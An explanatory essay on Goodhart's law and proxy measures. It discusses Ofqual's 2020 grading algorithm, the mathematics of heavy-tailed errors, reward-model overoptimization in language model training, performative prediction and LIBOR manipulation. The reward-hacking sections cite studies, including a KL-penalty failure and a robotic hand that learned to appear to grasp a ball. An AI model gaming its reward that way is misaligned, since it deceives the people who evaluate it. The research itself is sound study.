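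In the 2019 data, about a fifth of A-level entries would have been at least partly covered by the rule for small classes. Since teachers' grades tended to be generous, pupils in small classes had an advantage, and Paulden notes that small classes are more common in private schools. He suspected that larger classes received lower grades to compensate. Ofqual says it considered this but let the national totals rise instead. Pupils from larger classes still competed for university places with pupils who had been graded more generously.

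### The case against simply trusting teachers

The obvious alternative was to award the teachers' grades. Those couldn't be checked against exam results either, and Ofqual had good reason to think they were too high. Awarding them would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at A or above from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent. Between 2018 and 2019, the share at A or above had changed by about one percentage point.

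In 2011, teachers estimated GCSE English grades for 332,300 students who went on to sit the exam. They predicted that 77 per cent would get a grade C or above, and 65 per cent did. Teachers can overestimate grades without being careless or dishonest. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said they had predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. That is a defensible way to judge one pupil, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam, so the predictions are too high overall.

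Lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have corrected the national total, but it would have rewarded the most optimistic schools and punished the cautious ones. Ofqual's strongest argument for using each school's past results is that a pupil's grade shouldn't depend on how optimistic the head of department was. For larger classes, the method removed the advantage of optimistic predictions.

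The agreed profile could be used to check how many As the algorithm awarded, but not whether the right pupils received them. If every teacher had handed in the ranking upside down, with the weakest pupil first, each large class would still have kept its predicted distribution, and the national totals would have been much the same.

### Results day

Students received the calculated grades on 13 August. The share at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points, a small rise compared with the one teachers' proposed grades would have produced. But almost 40 per cent of teachers' grades had been lowered, as Paulden reports, and within hours heads of schools and colleges were protesting that many results made no sense. Ofqual had stressed that 96.4 per cent of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. Both figures can be true because most of the reductions were by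 a single grade, though even that can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

Four days later, under growing public pressure, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and reverted to the teachers' grades. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Paulden replied that the algorithm contained no machine learning, only a sequence of steps that people had designed and written by hand.

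The reversal was a political choice between two proxies, made without a measured outcome to test either one. Ofqual offered exams that autumn to anyone unhappy with a grade, but the results would have been a poor check on the algorithm because the students who chose to take them weren't typical and had months more to prepare or to forget the material.

### A test that knew the finishing order

Before using the algorithm, Ofqual compared eleven candidate models by back-testing them on 2019, a year when the real grades were already known. Each model predicted the 2019 grades from earlier years' data, and Ofqual counted how often the predicted grade matched the one the student had achieved. Some candidates used regression to estimate marks or grades from pupils' earlier results. Others, including the one Ofqual chose, started directly from the school's past grades. These direct models were among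 the most accurate and were easier to run across 157 qualifications. Ofqual could not fit one of the regression models to the GCSE data.

All the candidate models needed a ranking of the pupils in each class, but teachers hadn't submitted any in 2019, so Ofqual ranked pupils by the marks they had actually achieved in the exam. The ranking in the test therefore came from the results the model was supposed to predict, whereas in 2020 it would come from teachers, who would sometimes be wrong. This was a more serious limitation than the one Ofqual described as the "only limitation", which was that some pupils would be tied. Paulden, following Tom Haines of the University of Bath, described the algorithm as "peeking" at the true order.

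Suppose the school's predicted distribution for the class of 20 is exactly right, so two pupils earn an A*, six an A, eight a B and four a C. If the model has the true order, all 20 grades are correct. If the teacher's ranking is correct except for three swapped pairs of neighbours (second and third, eighth and ninth, sixteenth and seventeenth), each swap crosses a grade boundary, so six pupils get the wrong grade and accuracy falls to 70 per cent. Most swaps of neighbours would fall within a grade and change no results, but real teachers also make larger mistakes. Ofqual's test would have scored the model at 100 per cent however accurately the teachers ranked their pupils.

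Ofqual reported that the model was within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools and colleges with fewer than ten entries in the subject. This standard is lenient, since it would count all six misgraded pupils in the example as accurately graded. Exact matches were less common, and did not exceed 80 per cent for any A level in Ofqual's charts. In the two subjects that Ofqual broke down by size of entry, A-level biology and GCSE English language, accuracy generally fell as the entry got smaller. In biology, it was also lower at schools with weaker past results.

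Ofqual fairly argued that some of its figures were too pessimistic, because the tests left out the rule for small classes and, for most GCSEs, used fewer years of data than the live system would. But these effects don't make up for the missing ranking errors, which nobody measured. Ofqual also compared its accuracy with how often ordinary exam marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give, and found the two broadly similar. It included the condition "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct" in the body of the report, but left it out of the executive summary, which far more people would read.

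The leak did less harm to the choice of model. All eleven candidates used the same true ranking to hand out grades, so the leak made all of them look more accurate, and the test was still decent evidence of which one best predicted a school's distribution. But it could not compare the algorithm with the alternative that replaced it in August. Ofqual said it had no suitable data for checking methods that relied more on teachers' grades. The test was also poor evidence that any of the eleven should be used to decide pupils' grades.

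A lender can easily make the same mistake when testing a credit score on old loans, if the customer files include letters from debt collectors. The score will look very accurate because the letters were sent after the borrowers defaulted, but a new applicant's file has none. The remedy is to rebuild every input as it would have stood on the day of the decision, including its errors. If that is impossible, the tester can add errors of a realistic size and measure how far the accuracy falls.

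Ofqual had already used this technique to set the thresholds for small classes, where it simulated overgenerous teachers by moving 30 per cent of pupils up a grade, a figure it took from the research on past estimates. It could have done something similar with the rankings by shuffling the 2019 order until it matched the results only about as well as teachers' estimates usually do, then rerunning the test. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, was reviewing the algorithm when Paulden wrote that October. He and his fellow governors planned to ask the regulator for concrete recommendations on how to test and validate such models.

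## Why optimising a proxy can widen its error

Ofqual used a flawed test to choose its algorithm from eleven candidates, but the flaw did little harm to the choice because it raised all eleven scores. A flaw that raises some scores more than others is worse, because the highest score then tends to go to a candidate with a large error in its favour. With eleven candidates the effect is usually small, but a tuning algorithm may try millions of settings, and error may then account for most of the winning score. Optimisation pressure is how far tuning or selection has pushed the proxy above its ordinary level. More pressure sometimes keeps improving V, but it can also stop helping or do damage. The outcome depends mainly on how often very large errors occur and whether they coincide with a low V.

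### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy M equals the true value V plus noise, a case with an unusually high M probably has both a high V and noise that raised M, so V tends to fall short of M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

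Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. Suppose the true value V depends on the proxy M as V = M − M²/100, but people have only seen values of M between 0 and 5. In that range the squared term never exceeds 0.25, so V = M looks about right. At M = 50, V is only 25, its maximum, and at M = 100 it is back to zero. The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

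In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes whatever linked the proxy to the goal. Past wind speeds are a good guide to where to build a windmill, until there are so many windmills that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who drills general test-taking skill, which had helped pupils do well on two different tests. The two scores are M = X + e₁ and V = X + e₂, where X is the shared skill and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated errors. Once X is equally high for everyone, the scores vary only because of these errors, and M no longer predicts who has the higher V. The thermostat that opened a vent to warm its own sensor is a simpler case, which they call metric manipulation.

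Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with their own goals responds to the proxy. Suppose a city buys software by a benchmark score, M = V + X, where V is the product's actual value to the city and X is how closely it happens to fit the benchmark's questions. A vendor who knows this can enter products that have a high X and earn it a high profit. The product with the highest M will tend to have a high X, so the city will tend to choose one that suits the vendor. Campbell's law mostly describes this kind of Goodhart, because the police officers in Campbell's example were responding to the measure.

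The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional effects don't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection is partly fair, since noise inflates the top score even if nobody is trying to control anything. But central banks had picked whichever measure of money fitted the past best, so some of the collapse Goodhart saw may have been regressional.

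### How much of a high score is error

Suppose V and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A case turns up with M = 10. Its V might be 10 with no error, or 0 with an error of 10, or something in between. The likelihood of any particular split is proportional to

e^(−[V² + (10 − V)²]/2)

The sum of squares in the brackets is 100 if one part supplies all ten points, and only 50 if each supplies five. The even split is therefore the most likely, and because the curve is symmetrical around it, the expected V is 5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both means are zero,

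expected V = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

Half of this score is luck, but a case with twice the M still has twice the expected V.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid regressional Goodhart, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to beat, with "just use Bayes" as the remedy. Both can be right, because the shortfall is unavoidable but anyone who knows how noisy the score is can predict and discount for it. Discounting changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a candidate who scores 8 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected V of 6.4, which beats the 5 expected from a candidate who scores 10 with an error variance of 1.

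The result changes completely if the error instead follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This is also a bell-shaped curve, but its height is proportional to (1 + x²/3)⁻², which falls much more slowly far from the centre. Calculating the expected V for both kinds of error gives:

| M | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, t-distributed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
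| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

With the t-distributed error, the expected V peaks at about 1 when M is near 3. Beyond that, it falls as M rises and approaches 0, the average for a case picked at random. At M = 10, error accounts for about 9.6 of the ten points on average.

A total of 10 can come from a V and an error of 5 each, or from a V of 0 and an error of 10. A V of 0 is about 270,000 times as likely as a V of 5. If the error is normal, an error of 10 is about 19 quadrillion times less likely than an error of 5, so the even split is far more likely. If the error follows the t distribution, an error of 10 is only about 14 times less likely, so the case where V is 0 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split.

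The two errors give different results mainly because of their tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. The t-distributed error also has a larger variance, 3 instead of 1, but a normal error with a variance of 3 would still give an expected V of 2.5 at M = 10, and the expected V would keep rising with M. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Heavy tails also make high scores more common. A score above 10 occurs about once in 1.3 trillion cases with normal errors of variance 1, but about once in 900 with t-distributed errors, so a search through a few thousand candidates would find several.

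Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. They assume that the error is independent of V and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual), and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold for M rises, the average V among cases above it then approaches the average V across all cases. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because optimising ends up no better than not optimising. But if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as the normal distribution's is, and V has no upper limit, the average V among those cases rises without limit.

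Heavy tails can also make a common safeguard in training language models fail. Developers often train a model on a learned score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure this distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the original but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

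They then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two openly available scoring models. Scores for ordinary chatbot text looked approximately normally distributed. They also searched deliberately for high-scoring strings, but using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 while greatly increasing KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

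### Absent, benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether M and V still rise together among the highest-scoring cases. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation there falls to about zero, so that pushing M higher is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that pushing M higher does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, put more emphasis on the average V and define four outcomes as the threshold for M rises:

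| Form | Correlation of M and V above the threshold | Average V above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

The example with normal errors is benign because V can keep rising even as its correlation with M disappears. The correlation disappears because nearly all cases that score above 10 on M do so by only a few tenths, while their V still varies by about 0.7 either way. M is then nearly useless for ranking those cases against each other, although they are excellent as a group.

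The two papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. The example with t-distributed errors is strong by the 2024 definition, because above M = 3 a higher score goes with a lower V. It is only weak by the 2025 definition, because V settles at its ordinary average rather than its worst possible value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations of tails for V and the error. In the simplest, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. As selection favours higher M, the average V rises and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which probability falls as a fixed power of size, the average V rises and then drops back to where it started.

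This happens because a power-law error that has to exceed some minimum tends to overshoot it by an amount proportional to that minimum. Suppose the error's density falls as x⁻⁵ and the threshold is M = 10. A case with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and such cases average M = 13 when they pass. A case with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and the average is about 13.3. Among the cases that pass, those with lower V therefore have higher M on average, so M and V are negatively correlated.

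For a bounded V with errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be. If M and V have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. Few social measures come close to that. If the errors have heavy tails, a high correlation across ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that M tracks V at the very top of a ranking.

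These limits depend on V being bounded. In another of their examples, V also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error's, and the harm appears only when selection is as strict as about one case in four million. If the error has the lighter tail, stricter selection makes the proxy work better, and the correlation approaches 1.

### When the error depends on V

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of V, which is their least realistic assumption. A reader objected to it in response to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post in which Kwa and Thomas set out an earlier version of their argument. Smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. The error in that world grows because someone has maximised smiles, so it isn't random noise added to happiness.

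Dependence can help as well as harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider a normally distributed V with variance a and a normal error with variance b, where a is larger than b and the two have covariance c. For high scores, the average V is roughly

M × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 2 and b = 1, V is about two-thirds of M if V and the error are unrelated (c = 0). If c is 1, good cases also tend to have errors that raise their scores, and V falls to 0.6 of M. If c is −1, V is about equal to M, because the error tends to lower the scores of good cases and they reach a high score despite it. The form is benign in all three cases because V still rises with M.

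Kwa and colleagues show that the average V can stop rising with M even when the tails are light and the error averages zero at every V. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. M equals V exactly when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and inside that range the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. An M of 10 could come from a V of 10, but it is far more likely to come from a V inside the range with a large error. Kwa and colleagues say the average V tends to 0 as M rises. By direct calculation it tends to 1, because a V near the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error to produce the same M. Either way, the average V doesn't keep growing with M.

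Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and cases with a low V tend to have very large errors. As M rises, V falls towards zero, its minimum. A lighter tail makes V fall faster, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Above M = 100, the average V is about one ten-thousandth if the error's density falls as x⁻³, and about one hundred-millionth if it falls as x⁻⁵ (taking 1 as the smallest possible error). Errors that large are rarer under the lighter tail, so they occur only in cases with an even lower V.

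V can even fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but has a heavier tail when V is worse. Someone who checked only the error's average and variance would miss the problem.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm to show how such dependence could arise. Each item is a number, and the user likes items close to her own taste, which drifts towards whatever she has been shown. The proxy measured her satisfaction correctly except that it greatly underestimated how fast her taste would drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this toy model is compelling evidence about real platforms,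 but it shows that choosing the version with the best proxy score can give a terrible result, even when the proxy correlates well with true satisfaction overall and is wrong only about how people change.

### Goals that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also cause error by leaving out part of the purpose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but scores an automated system on only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

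Their main example is a social media feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is the easiest of the four to measure and well-being the hardest. The designer chooses to score the feed on revenue and engagement alone, so M is the sum of those two. Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and tuning then moves it through these states:

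| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the tuning improves both numbers, because the feed was earning too little. After M reaches 10, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in M, so V falls. Raising M from 14 to 14.1 eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being and lowers V by almost two points. The designer would see only the values for M, which never fall.

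Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the tuning settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value, because while any of it is left, the system can trade a little for more of an attribute the proxy includes. This needn't be a disaster, since a low minimum for one attribute may matter little. They also give the exact conditions under which V is certain to become arbitrarily bad. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the resource limits must prevent gains elsewhere from making up for the loss indefinitely. In the table, nothing can fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1.

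Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study a more general property. A proxy reward is hackable if some change in a system's behaviour raises the proxy's expected value and lowers the expected value of the true reward:

expected M rises, while expected V falls

The step from the second row of the table to the third is an example. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Skalse and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward makes such a change possible, though it may not happen. The step from the first row to the second used the same hackable proxy but improved both numbers, so a system tuned only that far would have served its designer well.

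### What the theorems leave open

This mathematics does not show that every proxy fails or that more optimisation always does harm. With normal, independent errors, V keeps rising as M rises. Even where optimisation eventually does harm, a moderate amount usually helps. With t-distributed errors, for example, selecting cases with M near 3 raises the expected V by one standard deviation.

Most of the theorems also describe what happens as M grows without limit, but in any real system M stays finite. Many of the theorems treat optimisation as keeping only the cases above a threshold, whereas training a neural network changes its parameters gradually. Training may never reach the cases with the largest errors, or it may reach them sooner than random sampling would.

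Knowing which theorem applies is harder in practice, because the tail of the error depends on extreme cases and a sample of ordinary cases contains few of them. Someone who compared M with outcomes for 100 typical cases could easily mistake t-distributed errors for normal ones and conclude that it was safe to optimise up to M = 10.

Capping the score, so that no single case can earn an enormous reward, is a precaution that needs less knowledge. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but note that it can introduce its own error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading system no incentive to distinguish a bad loss from a ruinous one.

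### A rise and fall in the laboratory

Gao and colleagues tested how these effects combine when people optimise language models. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then optimise a language model against the reward model's score. Checking the results at every stage would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

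They optimised answers against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model's own parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and recorded the gold score R along the way. The two fitted curves were

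best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they shrink, and both depend on the method and the proxy model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score on the best-of-n curve rises to a peak of 1 at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at d = 4, equivalent to picking the best of about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and falls, but at much larger values of d.

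Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. The proxy's own score generally kept rising, but they found no simple curve that fit it well enough to predict it.

Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. They also found that a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

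Simple noise can't explain why the gold score fell, because the expected V always rises with M when errors are normal and independent. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might reward longer answers because they were better in its training data, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible explanation. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so independent errors shouldn't have caused a fall. They suspect that outputs with a large error also tend to have a low V, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

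The experiment's main limitation is that the gold score was itself a proxy. It served as a reference score, a stronger measure that developers keep out of training and use to check the training score. It can show when a smaller model stops agreeing with a larger one, but not when people would have started to find the answers worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can differ from what people want, and that their setup doesn't capture this. They cite an earlier system trained on human feedback, in which a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's judgements might have given the hand a high score.

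## When the people being measured respond

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the language model changed only because an algorithm adjusted its parameters, but people can find out what earns points and change what they do. Manheim and Garrabrant's category of adversarial Goodhart covers people who exploit a proxy for their own ends, but a proxy can also lose its value when everyone responds honestly.

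### Effort moves to what earns the reward

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard model of this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test results may neglect her students' curiosity and creative thinking.

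Suppose a teacher spends x hours a week on exam practice and y hours on open discussion. She enjoys both, but each extra hour tires her more than the last, and time spent on one makes the other more tiring. The school pays a bonus for test results, worth b to her for each hour of exam practice. She chooses x and y to make this total as large as possible:

15(x + y) + bx − ½(x² + y² + xy)

The first term is her enjoyment, the second is the bonus and the third is her fatigue. Her best choice works out as

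x = 10 + 4b/3 and y = 10 − 2b/3

Let the proxy M equal x, so that test results measure exam practice exactly. Pupils need both activities, so let the true value V be x times y.

| Bonus b | Exam practice (M) | Discussion | Total hours | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 112 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 108 |
| 9 | 22 | 4 | 26 | 88 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works longer and loses little discussion time. V peaks when b is 3.75. Beyond that, the lost discussion lowers V more than the extra practice raises it. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because M already measures exam practice perfectly.

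The damage depends on how strongly the tasks compete. If the teacher cared about her total hours but not how she divided them, even a tiny bonus for exam practice would lead her to spend all her time on it. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract can then be a fixed salary with no bonus, even though the employer can measure one of the tasks well. But if exam practice made discussion less tiring, a bonus for practice would increase both.

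The bonus can also make test results rank teachers in the wrong order. Suppose first that there is no bonus and that teachers differ only in how much they enjoy the work. A teacher whose enjoyment is 15 per hour spends 10 hours on each activity, and one whose enjoyment is 18 spends 12. The second has better test results and a higher V (144 against 100), so the results rank the two correctly even though the test doesn't measure discussion. Now suppose that the school introduces a bonus, and that two teachers enjoy the work equally but value money differently, so the bonus is worth 3 to one and 9 to the other. The second has better results (22 against 14) but a lower V (88 against 112), so a school that still relied on test results to decide promotions would promote the wrong teacher.

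### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a related problem in machine learning. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever model the developer chooses. A prediction is performative if using the model changes the data. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, the quantity to minimise is

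performative risk = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the world in which those predictions are judged.

In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges borrowers more when it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default. As a made-up illustration, suppose that 10 per cent of a group would default at the basic interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. The bank predicts 10 per cent and finds that 15 per cent default. It retrains its model on the new data, predicts 15 per cent and finds that 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates converge at 20 per cent.

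Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the model affects the data weakly enough. In the bank's case, actual risk must rise by less than one point for each added point of predicted risk. If it rose by 1.2 points, each round of retraining would push predicted risk higher.

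A stable model can be worse than an available alternative. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment), the stable model has an average loss of 0.16. A model that predicted no risk for anyone would lead to a default rate of 10 per cent and an average loss of 0.10.

This complicates the idea of an anchor. The bank corrects its predictions every year by comparing them with real repayments. When it predicts that 20 per cent of borrowers will default, the prediction matches the outcome and needs no correction, even though the interest it charges causes half of those defaults. To discover that, the bank would have to offer some borrowers the basic rate regardless of their predicted risk and see how many repaid.

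### How banks set LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a proxy for the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) traces it to 1969, when a group of London-based banks introduced it to attract international borrowers such as the Shah of Iran. By 2012, it determined payments on contracts with a notional value of at least $300 trillion, according to *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (HM Treasury, 2012), a discussion paper from a British government inquiry. Notional value is the sum used to calculate a contract's interest, and is usually much more than either side stands to lose.

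Each working day, a panel of 6 to 18 banks estimated the interest rate they would pay to borrow from another bank just before 11 a.m. The news and data company Thomson Reuters collected the estimates for each of ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, discarded the highest and lowest, averaged the rest and published the resulting 150 rates at noon.

Contracts then reset automatically. A company might have agreed to pay three-month LIBOR plus 2 percentage points on a loan. If LIBOR was 4.05 per cent on the reset date, the company paid 6.05 per cent for the next three months.

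Before LIBOR came into use in the United States, each bank commonly priced variable loans from its own "prime rate", so borrowers had to shop around. A public benchmark let borrowers judge whether an offer was competitive, and spared both parties to a contract from negotiating the benchmark rate. But a bank on the LIBOR panel could also be a party to a contract that used the rate.

### Two reasons to misreport

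The first motive was reputation. LIBOR's administrators published each bank's estimate alongside the average, so a high estimate could suggest that other lenders considered the bank risky. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, this could raise a bank's borrowing costs or even start a run. Some banks therefore reported lower rates than they would have paid.

The second motive was profit. Banks held large positions in derivatives whose payments depended on LIBOR, and their traders sometimes asked the staff who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them slightly. Duffie and Stein reproduce messages from traders at Barclays. In one, from November 2005, a trader asked for a low one-month rate and a high three-month rate on the same day. Requests sometimes went through traders at other banks, and sometimes several banks coordinated their false figures.

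The two motives distort LIBOR differently. Banks worried about their reputation all push the rate down, and later research found that LIBOR had been persistently below banks' real borrowing costs. Traders might want the rate higher one day and lower the next, so their distortions could largely cancel out in a yearly average even though the traders still made money on particular days.

Reporters exposed the problem in the spring of 2008, partly because the banks' estimates were suspiciously close together even though some banks were clearly in more trouble than others. Thomson Reuters checked submissions mainly for typing errors and large jumps. Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and its compliance department mishandled three internal warnings. In June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined the bank £59.5 million, and US authorities fined it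 $360 million.

### What a false estimate could do

Accounts of the trimming rule differ. HM Treasury writes in one place that the calculation left out the highest and lowest estimates, and in another that it left out more of them for currencies with more banks. The full rule is usually described as removing roughly a quarter of the estimates at each end, so a panel of 16 banks lost the four highest and four lowest, and a panel of six lost one of each.

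In a hypothetical panel of six banks, A to F, the honest estimates are 4.00, 4.02, 4.04, 4.06, 4.08 and 4.10 per cent, in that order. With A and F removed, the average is 4.05 per cent. Bank D wants a lower rate, so it reports 3.90 per cent instead of 4.06.

| What the banks report | Estimates averaged | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4.02, 4.04, 4.06, 4.08 | 4.050 |
| D reports 3.90 | 4.00, 4.02, 4.04, 4.08 | 4.035 |
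| D reports 0 | 4.00, 4.02, 4.04, 4.08 | 4.035 |
| D and E both report 3.90 | 3.90, 4.00, 4.02, 4.04 | 3.990 |
| D and E both report 3.50 | 3.50, 4.00, 4.02, 4.04 | 3.890 |

The trimming removes D's false figure, but the rate still falls by 0.015 percentage points because A's 4.00, which the rule would otherwise have discarded, replaces D's honest 4.06 in the average. Trimming limits what one bank can achieve, since a report of zero has no more effect than 3.90. It offers much less protection against two banks, because the rule discards only one of their false figures and averages the other. The rate therefore keeps falling as they report lower numbers.

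A shift of 0.015 percentage points changes three months' interest on a $1 million loan by only about $37, but it is worth $375,000 on a $10 billion derivatives position. Duffie and Stein note that many of the documented cases involved misstatements of just a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### The transactions disappear

LIBOR estimates could, at least in principle, be checked against an outcome, the interest rate banks paid when they did borrow from one another. But the rules never required a bank to base its estimate on such loans, and the loans were becoming scarce.

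After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, banks were more afraid to lend to each other without collateral. Central banks also supplied them with plenty of cash, and new regulations encouraged them to find longer-term or secured funding. Duffie and Stein write that "most banks don't borrow at longer maturities from other banks on most days."

A group of market participants chaired by Duffie looked beyond loans between banks to see what evidence was left. It examined data from a unit of J.P. Morgan on commercial paper and certificates of deposit, two kinds of short-term debt that banks sell to a wide range of investors. The data covered roughly 40 to 45 per cent of unsecured bank borrowing. Between 2011 and early 2014, they contained about 25 to 30 three-month transactions on a typical day, worth around $1 billion, and one transaction on the quietest day of 2013. Outstanding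 swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for variable interest) that depended on three-month dollar LIBOR had a notional value of about $100 trillion.

Even an honest bank that hadn't taken out a three-month loan since the spring could only guess in the autumn what one would cost, and nobody could show that the guess was wrong. Economists have devised schemes that reward truthful reports even when no outcome is available to check them against, but LIBOR relied on the banks to report truthfully.

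### What "anchored" means to the regulators

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*, which sets standards for benchmarks of this kind. The principles require the data behind a benchmark to be "anchored by observable transactions" between independent buyers and sellers. Organisations that run benchmarks should also consider how large the underlying market is compared with the trading that depends on the benchmark, and periodically review whether that market has shrunk too far.

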